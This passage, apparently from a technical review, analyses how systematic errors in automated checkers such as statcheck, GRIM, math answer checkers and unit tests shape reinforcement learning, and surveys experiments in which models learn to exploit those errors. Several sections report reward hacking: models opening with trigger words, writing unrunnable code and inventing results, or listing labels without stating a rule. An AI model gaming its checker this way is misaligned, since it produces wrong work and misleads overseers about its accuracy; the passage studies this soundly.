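The three-group example satisfies this condition for a critic that sees which group a result belongs to but not whether the test was one-tailed. In the middle group, the flag rate is 0.96 for the one-tailed 30% and 0.36 for the rest. The average for the group is 0.54, exactly the rate under random errors. The critic makes 156 mistakes, and correcting with the average rates reduces them to 116. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends on the critic as well as the checker, and a critic given more of the paper to read can learn to reproduce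 errors that would otherwise have been harmless noise.

Hiding the feature is difficult, though, because deleting the words "one-tailed" leaves other clues, such as a stated prediction about the direction of an effect or a p-value that is half what the test statistic implies. Independence also fails if one-tailed tests are more common in one subfield, and a critic that recognises the subfield will then learn to flag its results more often.

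The feature must also be common enough in the training data. If a checker always flags a certain kind of sound result, the critic can learn the pattern from a few examples, but a weaker pattern takes more. If a feature raises the false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.40, the critic needs roughly 80 sound results with that feature before the gap exceeds two standard errors. Mechanical checkers can produce enough labels for the critic to learn even rare patterns. A feature found in one result in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in the 250,000 p-values that Nuijten and colleagues checked. More labels make random errors tolerable, but they also expose the critic to more of the checker's systematic errors.

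When a critic learns from labels or from rewards for agreement, the harm is limited. In the example, the blind spot can cause at most 240 false alarms per 1,000 results. The harm has no such limit when a critic is rewarded for confirmed criticisms, but training can reinforce the habit only if the critic sometimes criticises a result with the feature. If it does so once in 100 outputs, about 8% of groups of eight contain an example. If it does so once in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 contains one. Even rare false confirmations matter, because GRPO strongly reinforces one that occurs in an otherwise unrewarded group.

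### How a blind spot turns the policy gradient

Under random errors, the expected policy gradient has the right direction when the reward is for confirmed criticisms. The proof requires the checker's errors to be independent of what the critic writes, given whether it is right. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and show in an appendix that this leaves a covariance in the gradient. They derive it for the weights of their forward correction. For an ordinary reward it takes the form

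E[r̃s] = J × (true gradient) + E[Cov(r̃, s | r*)],

where s = ∇log π(y | x), as before, and J comes from the average error rates over the critic's current outputs. The covariance is zero if every baseless criticism has the same chance of a reward and so does every correct one. If some kinds of baseless criticism earn more than others, it pushes the critic towards them.

Suppose that 30% of a critic's baseless criticisms concern one-tailed results, and that a single parameter controls this share and nothing else. All the criticisms it affects are wrong, so the true gradient for this parameter is zero, and any movement in it comes from the checker's mistakes. The checker rewards the one-tailed criticisms and no other baseless ones, so the covariance among baseless criticisms is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. Backward correction divides the reward by J, which increases the covariance to 0.35. The correction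 rescales both parts of the gradient equally, so it cannot correct the gradient's direction.

As the critic shifts towards one-tailed results, the share of baseless criticisms that earn a reward, ρ₀, rises from 0.30 towards 1, while ρ₁ stays at 0.10. J therefore falls from 0.60 towards −0.10, crossing zero when 90% of baseless criticisms concern one-tailed results.

The decline may not be visible at first. Suppose that in each paper the critic can criticise a real flaw, a sound one-tailed result or another sound result, and that it initially picks them 20%, 24% and 56% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.90, 1 and 0, so the overall average is 0.42. The first two rewards are above that average, so correct criticisms initially become more common. Once the critic has stopped criticising other sound results, only the first two options remain, and training favours the baseless criticism of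 one-tailed results because its average reward is higher. If the checker never missed a flaw, the two rewards would be equal and training would no longer favour either option.

Cai and colleagues treat ρ₀ and ρ₁ as averages when errors depend on content, and do not claim that their corrections remove all the bias. They recommend combining the correction with a more robust checker, or with a model of how reliability varies, if superficial features of the text predict the checker's verdicts.

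### Missed flaws and false flags

For a critic that earns rewards for confirmed criticisms, systematic false negatives remove part of the signal. If the checker cannot read tables, a correct criticism of a table earns nothing, the same as a baseless one. J(x) is zero there, and the covariance moves the critic from correct criticisms of tables to correct criticisms of running text. The critic can remain accurate, but it stops criticizing tables. According to Egashira and colleagues, systematic false negatives only delay training because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. This is harmless if the trigger is formatting, but if it is a whole category of flaw, the critic stops reporting that category. For example, statcheck finds only 60% of significance tests. A critic that learns to avoid the rest will miss about 40% of the flaws, assuming flaws are equally common in the tests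 statcheck finds and the tests it misses.

Systematic false positives reward the critic for being wrong, and each reward makes the same kind of error more likely. An error that the checker consistently misses can therefore spread from a few outputs to most of what the critic writes.

The distinction does not apply to the other two training methods. A critic trained on labels copies both kinds of error, so if the checker passes every result in a table, the critic learns that results in tables are sound. A critic rewarded for agreeing with the checker is rewarded for calling a flawed result sound whenever the checker misses the flaw. Choosing a cautious checker, with few false flags and many missed flaws, protects a developer only if the critic is rewarded for confirmed criticisms.

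### Corrupted reward channels

If verdicts can't reveal a blind spot, even a critic that allows for one may do no better. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for agents in general. In its model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets, getting a high score but losing every race. The observed reward in such a state is wrong on every visit, so averaging over repeated visits does not help.

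An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good states are bad and the corruption hides the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way, so it loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other.

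That result allows every reward to be false, which is too pessimistic for a checker that is usually right. Everitt and colleagues therefore add favourable conditions. The agent can reach any state and stay there, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and only a few states are actually corrupt. Even if an agent knows all this and maximises its expected true reward, its average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n in the worst case, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states and a maximum reward of 1, this is 0.99.

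Two corrupt states are enough to make the agent fail. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs. Its observations cannot rule out a world in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless, while another corrupt state that looks poor has the highest true reward.

These are worst cases, and developers usually know something about their checkers. For example, statcheck's documentation warns about one-tailed tests. The theorem shows that such knowledge must come from outside the reward, however well the agent reasons.

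Everitt and colleagues say the difficulty arises because an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the observed reward is too high, no other observation can reveal the error. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from elsewhere, either from one state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward.

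The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent observes from, as with a faulty sensor. A checker's blind spot depends on the item being checked, so repeated runs of the same checker would all return the same wrong result. Everitt and colleagues suggest that systematic misevaluation needs different assumptions. For a critic, the closest equivalents to an outside observation are a second checker with different blind spots and careful human review of some items.

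They also propose limiting how hard the agent optimises. An agent that chooses at random among many states with high observed rewards is less likely to end up in a corrupt one, provided that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. A KL penalty has a similar effect on a critic. Without GRPO's standardisation, the best critic under a penalty with coefficient k gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/k). In the example with three choices, a coefficient of 0.3 leaves 36% of criticisms correct, compared with 20% at the start. At 0.001, the value Cai and colleagues used, almost none are correct. Under random errors, a strong penalty only limits the critic's improvement, but when the checker has a blind spot, it also keeps the critic from fully exploiting the checker's mistakes.

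## Whether real checkers err at random

The two views use the same algebra but differ on the empirical question of whether α(x) and β(x) are roughly constant for the checkers people use. An average error rate can't settle this. Auditors have to establish the truth independently of the checker and then examine which inputs it gets wrong. Among checkers of research, statcheck has the fullest evidence, because its developers and critics have argued over its error rates since 2016.

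### statcheck

Statcheck's developers report in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) that the program flags between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistent results and passes between 96.0% and 100% of consistent ones, depending on the assumptions and settings. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt used their data to argue that it catches only 51.8% of inconsistent results. According to the counts in his postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, out of 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29, wrongly flagged 19 and missed an estimated 27 inconsistencies. It did not recognise 435 tests.

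The two sides seem to be using different denominators. Since 29 is 85.3% of 34, the developers' lowest figure probably leaves out the tests that the program could not read. In that case, only five of the 27 missed inconsistencies were in tests it had read. The table gives the error rates with both denominators, based on this assumption.

| | All 1,120 tests | The 685 tests it could read |
|---|---|---|
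| Inconsistent tests | 56 | 34 |
| β (inconsistent tests not flagged) | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| α (consistent tests flagged) | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| J | 0.50 | 0.82 |

J therefore depends heavily on how unread tests are treated. The high overall accuracy that Nuijten (2018) reports in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* is less informative than J, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of these tests.

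The false flags are also unevenly spread. Schmidt checked the program's reports on two of his own papers. In the first, it read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes. In the second, it read 51 of 82 tests and flagged 17, of which one was a real mistake. The two papers therefore had 30 false flags between them, compared with the roughly four expected if false flags fell at random on 2.9% of consistent tests.

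Schmidt wrote about these papers because statcheck had flagged them, so they are not typical. But the main cause of the mismatches in the first paper would recur in any similar paper. He had adjusted his p-values with the Huynh-Feldt correction, which accounts for violated assumptions in repeated measurements of the same people. Like most researchers at the time, he printed the original degrees of freedom next to the corrected p-values, so the two did not match.

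Schmidt points out that a paper that wrongly omits such a correction passes the check, because its numbers match. If the omission counts as a flaw, the program flags sound results of this kind and passes flawed ones. In the extreme case, it does this for every such result, and J(x) equals −1.

The two sides also disagreed about how common corrections are. The developers' first search found the word "Bonferroni" in 0.3% of 37,717 articles, while Schmidt found it in 7.6% of about 800 papers in his own collection. The 2017 validity study acknowledged that corrections were more common than the first estimate, but found that they do not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology as a whole. A type of checker error that hardly changes the average can still affect most verdicts in a subfield where repeated measurements are routine.

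One-tailed tests cause false flags in statcheck that even its optional setting doesn't prevent. If the effect goes in the opposite direction to the prediction, the correct one-tailed p-value is 1 − p/2 instead of p/2. According to *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the program can't detect this case, so it flags the correct value as an error.

Other errors come from the way the program reads text. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024), who has developed a competing extraction tool, ran the program on 187 made-up strings. When he labelled 52 results with single letters, it read 46 of them and treated 43 as chi-square tests, whatever the letter. It made the same mistake with R², a measure of how well a model fits. It also missed "t(12)=1.2, d=3.4, p=.56" because an effect size stands between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen expects such misses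 to become more common as journals ask for effect sizes and confidence intervals, so β may rise even if the program stays the same. His strings show which formats fail, but not how often authors use them.

Nearly all these errors depend on something printed in the paper, such as the name of a correction, the layout of a result or the letter in front of it. A critic that reads the same text can learn to predict them.

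### The GRIM test

GRIM, a test devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is possible. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their mean must be a multiple of 1/20, so it can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47.

We can work out GRIM's errors by arithmetic. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, a mean of 66/19, or 3.47, is correct, but a checker set for 20 answers flags it. If each person's score is the average of five questions, the mean can be any multiple of 1/100, so 3.47 is also possible.

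GRIM misses more errors as the sample size grows. With 20 people, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so a wrong mean with random decimals has a 20% chance of passing. With 80 people, the chance is about 80%. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean passes and J is zero. An audit of a whole journal would average these chances into a single miss rate, β. But papers print their sample sizes, so a critic trained on GRIM's verdicts would learn that large studies never report wrong means.

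### Answer checkers in mathematics

Researchers have measured checkers more closely in mathematics, where a program compares a model's answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. Papers on RLVR call a wrongly rejected answer a false negative. But for a critic that looks for mistakes, a rejection is a flag, so wrong rejections count towards α and wrong acceptances towards β.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematical data sets. For ground truth, they asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the reference, and two people checked a sample of 1,000 of its judgements. Agreement was high (kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect). At least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 5% to 22% of right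 answers, depending on the checker and the data set.

The 99% is a share of accepted answers, so it doesn't directly give β. On the hardest data set, one checker accepted 87.7% of right answers, and 98.8% of the answers it accepted were right. If four in five answers were right, it would have accepted about 4% of the wrong ones, which is still a small error rate, and its J would be about 0.83.

But the error rates varied widely. On general science questions, the same three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. One checker rejected "45°" because the reference was π/4, and another error involved a formula written out in full instead of in standard notation. A critic trained on such verdicts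 could learn to object to unfamiliar notation.

An audit described by Gupta and Joshi found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. Most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. As a share of rejected answers, this figure is a false discovery rate and can't be used as α in the correction formulas.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is certainly a mistake and no judge is needed. The audit covered 4,990 reference answers, 43 kinds of rewriting and four checkers, two of which were configurations of the same software library. The checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Part of this range may reflect different inputs, because each checker was scored only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle,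 although Xin describes the inputs as identical.

The rejections clustered strongly. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of the library's default configuration. For example, it accepts ½ written in LaTeX (a typesetting language) but rejects it when a full stop follows. The same checker made no errors on some other rewritings, including a different LaTeX command for fractions. These percentages do not estimate α for real answers, because models don't produce the rewritings at the rates Xin chose. But they show that changing one character can move the error probability from near 0 to 1.

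The audit also found wrong acceptances that follow an exact rule. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. When Xin changed reference answers by 1, the checker rejected all 1,081 wrong answers where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. The average error rate was 16.0%, but the rate for each answer was either 0 or 100%. When the reference is 10,000 or more, this checker gives no information about mistakes of this size, and no correction based on the 16% would restore it.

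In a second paper, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined real answers. A small Qwen model answered 24,998 questions eight times each. Checker errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers carried about as much information about checker errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with text units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

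Question difficulty could also produce a correlation, as Xin acknowledges, so this is weaker evidence against random errors than it looks. Suppose that a checker rejects a random 40% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. If the model always answers half the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, all the checker's errors fall on the questions the model gets right. The correlation within questions is then 0.25, even though the errors are class-conditional. To test the assumption, we would need the correlation within questions among answers with the same true label.

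The paper also doesn't say how it identified errors. It has human labels for 5,556 answers but calculated the correlation only from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers. The correlation of 0.53 may therefore partly reflect how often the model was right. Some correlation is still certain, because a deterministic checker gives the same verdict whenever the model repeats an answer to the same question.

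### Program tests and proofs

Tests of computer programs often err in the other direction, passing faulty programs that happen to work on the inputs tested. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests had evidently accepted many wrong programs. These errors were systematic, because a program that fails only on an untested input, such as an empty list, passes every time.

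A larger test suite can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines 2,821 programs that passed a weak set of tests and then failed an extended one. Its auditors checked all of them against written rules for each task. Some programs had failed because the extra tests were wrong, used invalid inputs, or expected a different convention. Others had only run out of time or memory. As the auditors corrected their rules, the share of programs they judged wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. Treating the extended tests as the truth would have more than doubled the count of wrong acceptances.

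*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of deliberately weak checkers, gives more direct evidence that wrong acceptances fall into distinct kinds. One of its checkers tests tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. When it checked only field names, it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding five further checks one at a time reduced this to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally 0. Each drop is close to 62 or three times 62, which suggests that each new check removed one or more whole kinds of mistake. Random errors would not disappear in blocks like this. The final zero covers only the kinds of mistake in the test set.

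The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, accept some wrong repairs and reject some correct ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an attacker that could keep revising its attempts found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. With only one attempt, it succeeded on 18.4%. These figures count tasks where the attacker found a loophole. The share of ordinary wrong repairs that pass could be much lower.

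OpenAI audited the same benchmark in February 2026 and found the opposite fault. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed to solve, where faulty tests are more likely, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit shows only that at least 16% of all its problems have such tests. A correct solution that these tests reject will fail every time a model submits it.

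Such errors can also occur with formal proofs. Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, verifies every step by strict logical rules, but it can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If someone mistranslated the original problem, a valid proof may prove something trivial, or a solvable problem may become unprovable. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks in 2026 and reported 4,833 findings of both sorts, 398 of them mechanically proven, according to Gupta and Joshi. The count mixes different kinds of fault and doesn't measure how often Lean accepts a bad answer, so it can't supply α or β. But a mistranslated statement affects every proof of that problem, so the resulting errors are far from random.

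### What decides the direction of the errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. A program that compares work with one expected form tends to reject valid alternatives, as the mathematics checkers do with unusual notation. A program that tests only a few consequences of correctness tends to accept work that is wrong in other respects. statcheck tends to make both kinds of error, because it recognizes only one reporting format and tests only whether three numbers agree.

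Error rates also depend on who wrote the tests. In the study of SWE-bench Verified loopholes, a language model wrote additional tests to close them. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the benchmark's own reference solution, so the additions exchanged wrong acceptances for wrong rejections. A developer therefore can't assume that unit tests or rule-based checkers have a typical α and β that carry over from one project to another.

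### Where the noise model still fits

GRIM can raise a false flag when a respondent skipped a question. If the paper doesn't mention the skipped question, the critic can't detect it, just as it can't detect digits lost in rounding, so these false flags are close to random. Time limits can also cause nearly random errors if a program passes or fails depending on how busy the computer is, and these errors may change when the same program runs again.

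Some features are easier to hide from the critic than a one-tailed test is. If a mathematics checker rejects answers that end in a full stop, removing the full stops before the critic reads the answers would make the errors much harder for it to predict. But a developer who knows about this problem could instead remove the full stops before the checker runs and avoid the errors.

The developer can also estimate separate error rates for recognisable groups, such as results with and without a corrected p-value. This works if the errors within each group are roughly random. Sometimes a finer division only shows that the errors follow a rule, as with the off-by-one answers, where the error rate was 0 on one side of 10,000 and 100% on the other. In the group with a 100% error rate, the right labels can't be recovered from the checker's verdicts, so the developer needs another source of labels.

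## Experiments on which checker errors a trained model picks up

To test whether training makes a model repeat a checker's mistakes, an experimenter has to score every output twice, once with the faulty checker and once against the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues did this by choosing a task with exact answers and deliberately adding errors to the checker.

### Injected errors in arithmetic

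Two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were trained to work out sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", with three to six numbers each. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every output earns the same reward. Each step used 64 new sums and four answers to each.

The experiments corrupted the checker in one way at a time. Random errors reversed the verdict on right or wrong answers with a fixed probability. Systematic false negatives withheld rewards from right answers that used a certain format. Systematic false positives rewarded wrong answers that were close enough to the right one or contained a certain word.

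The results fall into four categories. Training is ideal if it matches a run with an accurate checker, and delayed if it lags behind that run but reaches a similar accuracy. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too low. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums.

| Checker error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
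| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with displayed formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

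Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. OLMo's score fell by 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. That is a large gap to attribute to delayed training, though more training might have closed it. Systematic false negatives did little harm. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

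Systematic false positives did far more damage, and the two trigger words had very different effects. In the "Certainly" run, the model opened with that word and then usually did the sum correctly. In the "python" run, it wrote code it couldn't run and made up a result instead of doing the arithmetic. Both habits earned a reward every time.

Scores plateau when nearly every output earns a reward, because the model learns nothing from a group of outputs that all get the same reward. With the 10% tolerance, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% with less random sampling, so much of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may come from more predictable outputs rather than better arithmetic.

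The pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But a different starting model could change the outcome. A small instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so the checker's error never occurred and training went as if the checker were accurate. The same model collapsed under almost every numerical tolerance, whereas the two original models had only levelled off. Egashira and colleagues think the model collapsed because it could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did not encourage improvement.

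### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t. They compute each output's advantage from its true reward, as GRPO would with a perfect checker, and average it over the set Sₜ of outputs that contain the pattern:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in Sₜ.

A positive value means that outputs with the pattern are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions.

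For example, suppose a critic writes eight criticisms of a paper and four are right. The true reward has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right criticism has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If four criticisms quote the degrees of freedom and three of those are right, the conditional advantage of quoting them is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5. If two criticisms mention one-tailed tests and both are wrong, the conditional advantage of mentioning them is −1. A checker that rewarded every criticism quoting the degrees of freedom would therefore encourage a habit associated with correct criticisms, whereas rewarding every mention of one-tailed tests would encourage one associated with mistakes.

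Egashira and colleagues tested the idea in about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the runs show the main pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
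| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with right answers, and accuracy levelled off. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended mostly on how common the phrase was at the start. A rare phrase became rarer as the model learned to give right answers, so the checker's error stopped occurring, but a common phrase came to dominate the model's answers before that could happen.

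These four runs don't fit Gupta and Joshi's report that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two numbers. "Let me verify" has a product of −0.008 and did no harm, while "add the first" has a product of +0.011 and caused a plateau. The sign and the frequency have to be considered separately. Frequency may also not fully explain the last result. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions given to the model, which learned to repeat them endlessly, and few phrases are so easy to learn to repeat.

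Whether the model exploits the error also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not end in complete collapse. At 50%, the model did not exploit the error at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity uses only true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the checker errs. A simpler explanation is that, in this setting, right answers always earn a reward. If wrong answers with the trigger earn one only half the time, the model gets more reward from trying to answer correctly once it succeeds often enough. If the trigger always works, a wrong answer containing it earns as much as a right one, and the model can learn to use the trigger because that is easier.

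### One-sided tolerance and occasional true rewards

A checker with a numerical tolerance normally accepts answers on both sides of the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues removed one side, halving the accepted range. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse results, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's answers scatter around some value with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that centers its answers on 100 earns a reward 95% of the time, and moving the center up or down reduces its reward. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, centering on 100 earns a reward 48% of the time, but centering on 105 earns one 68% of the time. The narrower range therefore trains the model to overestimate, while the wider range mainly removes the incentive to be precise. A false-positive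 rate measured before training would wrongly rank the narrower checker as the better one.

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. In the runs that would otherwise have levelled off, using the accurate checker in one step out of ten mostly removed the harm. In the "python" run, infrequent use only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the accurate checker in every second step to prevent it.

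In most cases the model kept using the trigger despite this treatment and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then rewarded everything, so only the accurate checker still provided a training signal. A harmless opening word can be combined with correct work in this way, but a baseless criticism is wrong whatever else accompanies it, so a critic would probably need true rewards as often as the "python" run did.

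### Program tests that leaked on their own

The injected errors were designed to be easy to study, and errors in existing checkers might be harder for a model to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study whose auditors examined 2,821 wrongly accepted programs, compared training runs on a real set of weak tests. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 extra tests per task, with everything else the same. The study fixed its main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

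Over five pairs of runs, reward was 8.37 points higher in the runs trained with the weak tests than in those trained with the extra tests. On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests did better by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The model also did not learn to exploit the weak tests more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

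The wrong programs mostly came from mistakes the model already made before training. On most tasks where such programs were common, untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. The number of wrongly accepted programs before training also predicted where they would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

One reason for the lack of growth is that GRPO compares rewards within a group, so it favours neither a right program nor a wrong one when both pass and earn the same reward. Every passing program was wrong in only about 12% of the groups where any passed. Even in those groups, the reward did not teach the model one general trick. The task with the most confirmed wrong programs had 55, all different.

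But the experiment could have shown only a small loss, because both kinds of run raised accuracy on the new tasks from the same benchmark by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. The study's upper limit for the loss from the weak tests, 0.75 points, is about a quarter of that gain. In the arithmetic experiments, an accurate checker raised Qwen's accuracy by 65 points.

Longer training might also have changed the result, so the study trained two other model families for 800 steps. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in either. This is good evidence for one family, but the test on the other would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

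### Wrong answers taken from the model itself

Even a perfect comparison program gives wrong rewards when the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this using a mathematics model's wrong answers as references. Earlier researchers had treated the same data as entirely mislabeled and found that training on it still worked well. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and removed 16.4% of the items, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right, leaving 12,769 problems.

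Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers gave an accuracy 9 points lower on a standard benchmark than training on right ones. This was no better than rewarding the model only for using the required answer format. The model reached the wrong answers easily because they were its own typical mistakes. It earned about 2.5 times as much reward as on correct data, and its outputs became less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

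Zhu and Kang then mixed right and wrong references equally and tried five improved training methods, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, set to the true error rates. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct data.

The failure of forward correction follows from its formula. If half of the references are wrong, right answers go unrewarded about half the time, so ρ₁ is 0.5. Forward correction then gives rewarded answers a weight of +0.5 and the others −0.5. On a problem with a wrong reference, every right answer gets −0.5, and an answer that matches the wrong reference gets +0.5. The average error rate is accurate across the whole set but wrong for each problem, because the checker rejects either all right answers to a problem or none of them.

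The same happened with human errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 database queries from a widely used training set and found faults in 62% of them. Across five larger models, training on the uncorrected queries lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Forward correction did not consistently help and made one model clearly worse.

"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results. The mathematics model lost 1.5 points on average when 10% of the references were wrong, and when 50% were wrong it lost a little over 3 of the 9 points that correct references had added beyond formatting. But the losses rose steadily with the share of wrong references, and knowing that share did not help recover the lost points.

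### A logic checker that tests only the labels

No single trick worked on every task in the study of leaky tests, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker with a loophole that works on every task. The model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives each train the right label, so a list of the eastbound trains passes without stating any rule.

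A stricter checker closes the loophole by renaming the trains before it tests the answer, so a list of the old names fails while a rule about red cars still works. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only which checker supplied the reward.

In the run trained with the weak checker, the reward from that checker and the score under the stricter one rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the run trained with the stricter checker. There was only one run of each kind, but the contrast is clear, and it shows that a nearly harmless checker can become harmful partway through training. An audit of the early outputs would have found hardly any lists.

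Tests of finished models suggest why the lists appeared late. The models that Helff and colleagues tested gave 40 lists across the ten easiest levels of the task and 458 across the ten hardest. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gave lists on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, while the much stronger GPT-5 did so on one. A model that can't find the rule has no right answer to give instead of a list. The same may have happened in training once the model had learned the tasks it could solve.

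Models trained without this kind of reinforcement learning never gave such lists. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment because the models differ in many other ways, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how the closed ones were trained.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the findings in the literature by asking whether the model can trigger the error. If one of the model's habits triggers it, training can spread that habit to every question. If the error belongs to particular questions, the model can't make those questions come up more often, so the harm is gradual or limited. The table groups the results by this distinction and also shows how common the error was at the start.

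| Experiment | What earned a false reward | At the start | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | One habit, on any question | Within reach | Took over |
| The same trigger, instruction-trained model | The same habit | Never occurred | No effect |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Different wrong programs for each task | About 15% of rewarded programs | No growth |
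| Zhu and Kang | One wrong answer per question | Common | Model's own mistakes reinforced |
| Helff and colleagues | One habit, on any task | Very rare | Spread after step 250 |

The "python" results show that reach is necessary, because a false reward can't teach a behaviour that never occurs. But reach and starting frequency don't fully explain which errors a model picks up. The wrong programs in the leaky tests were common from the start but did not spread, most likely because they had no habit in common for training to reinforce. The lists of trains were very rare but spread anyway, perhaps because the model had run out of honest ways to earn more reward. Starting frequency seems to matter mainly relative to how often the model is right.

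Whether a model picks up a checker's error also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a language model as the judge. Five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, after the model being trained happened to produce them and the judge accepted them. A single successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe.

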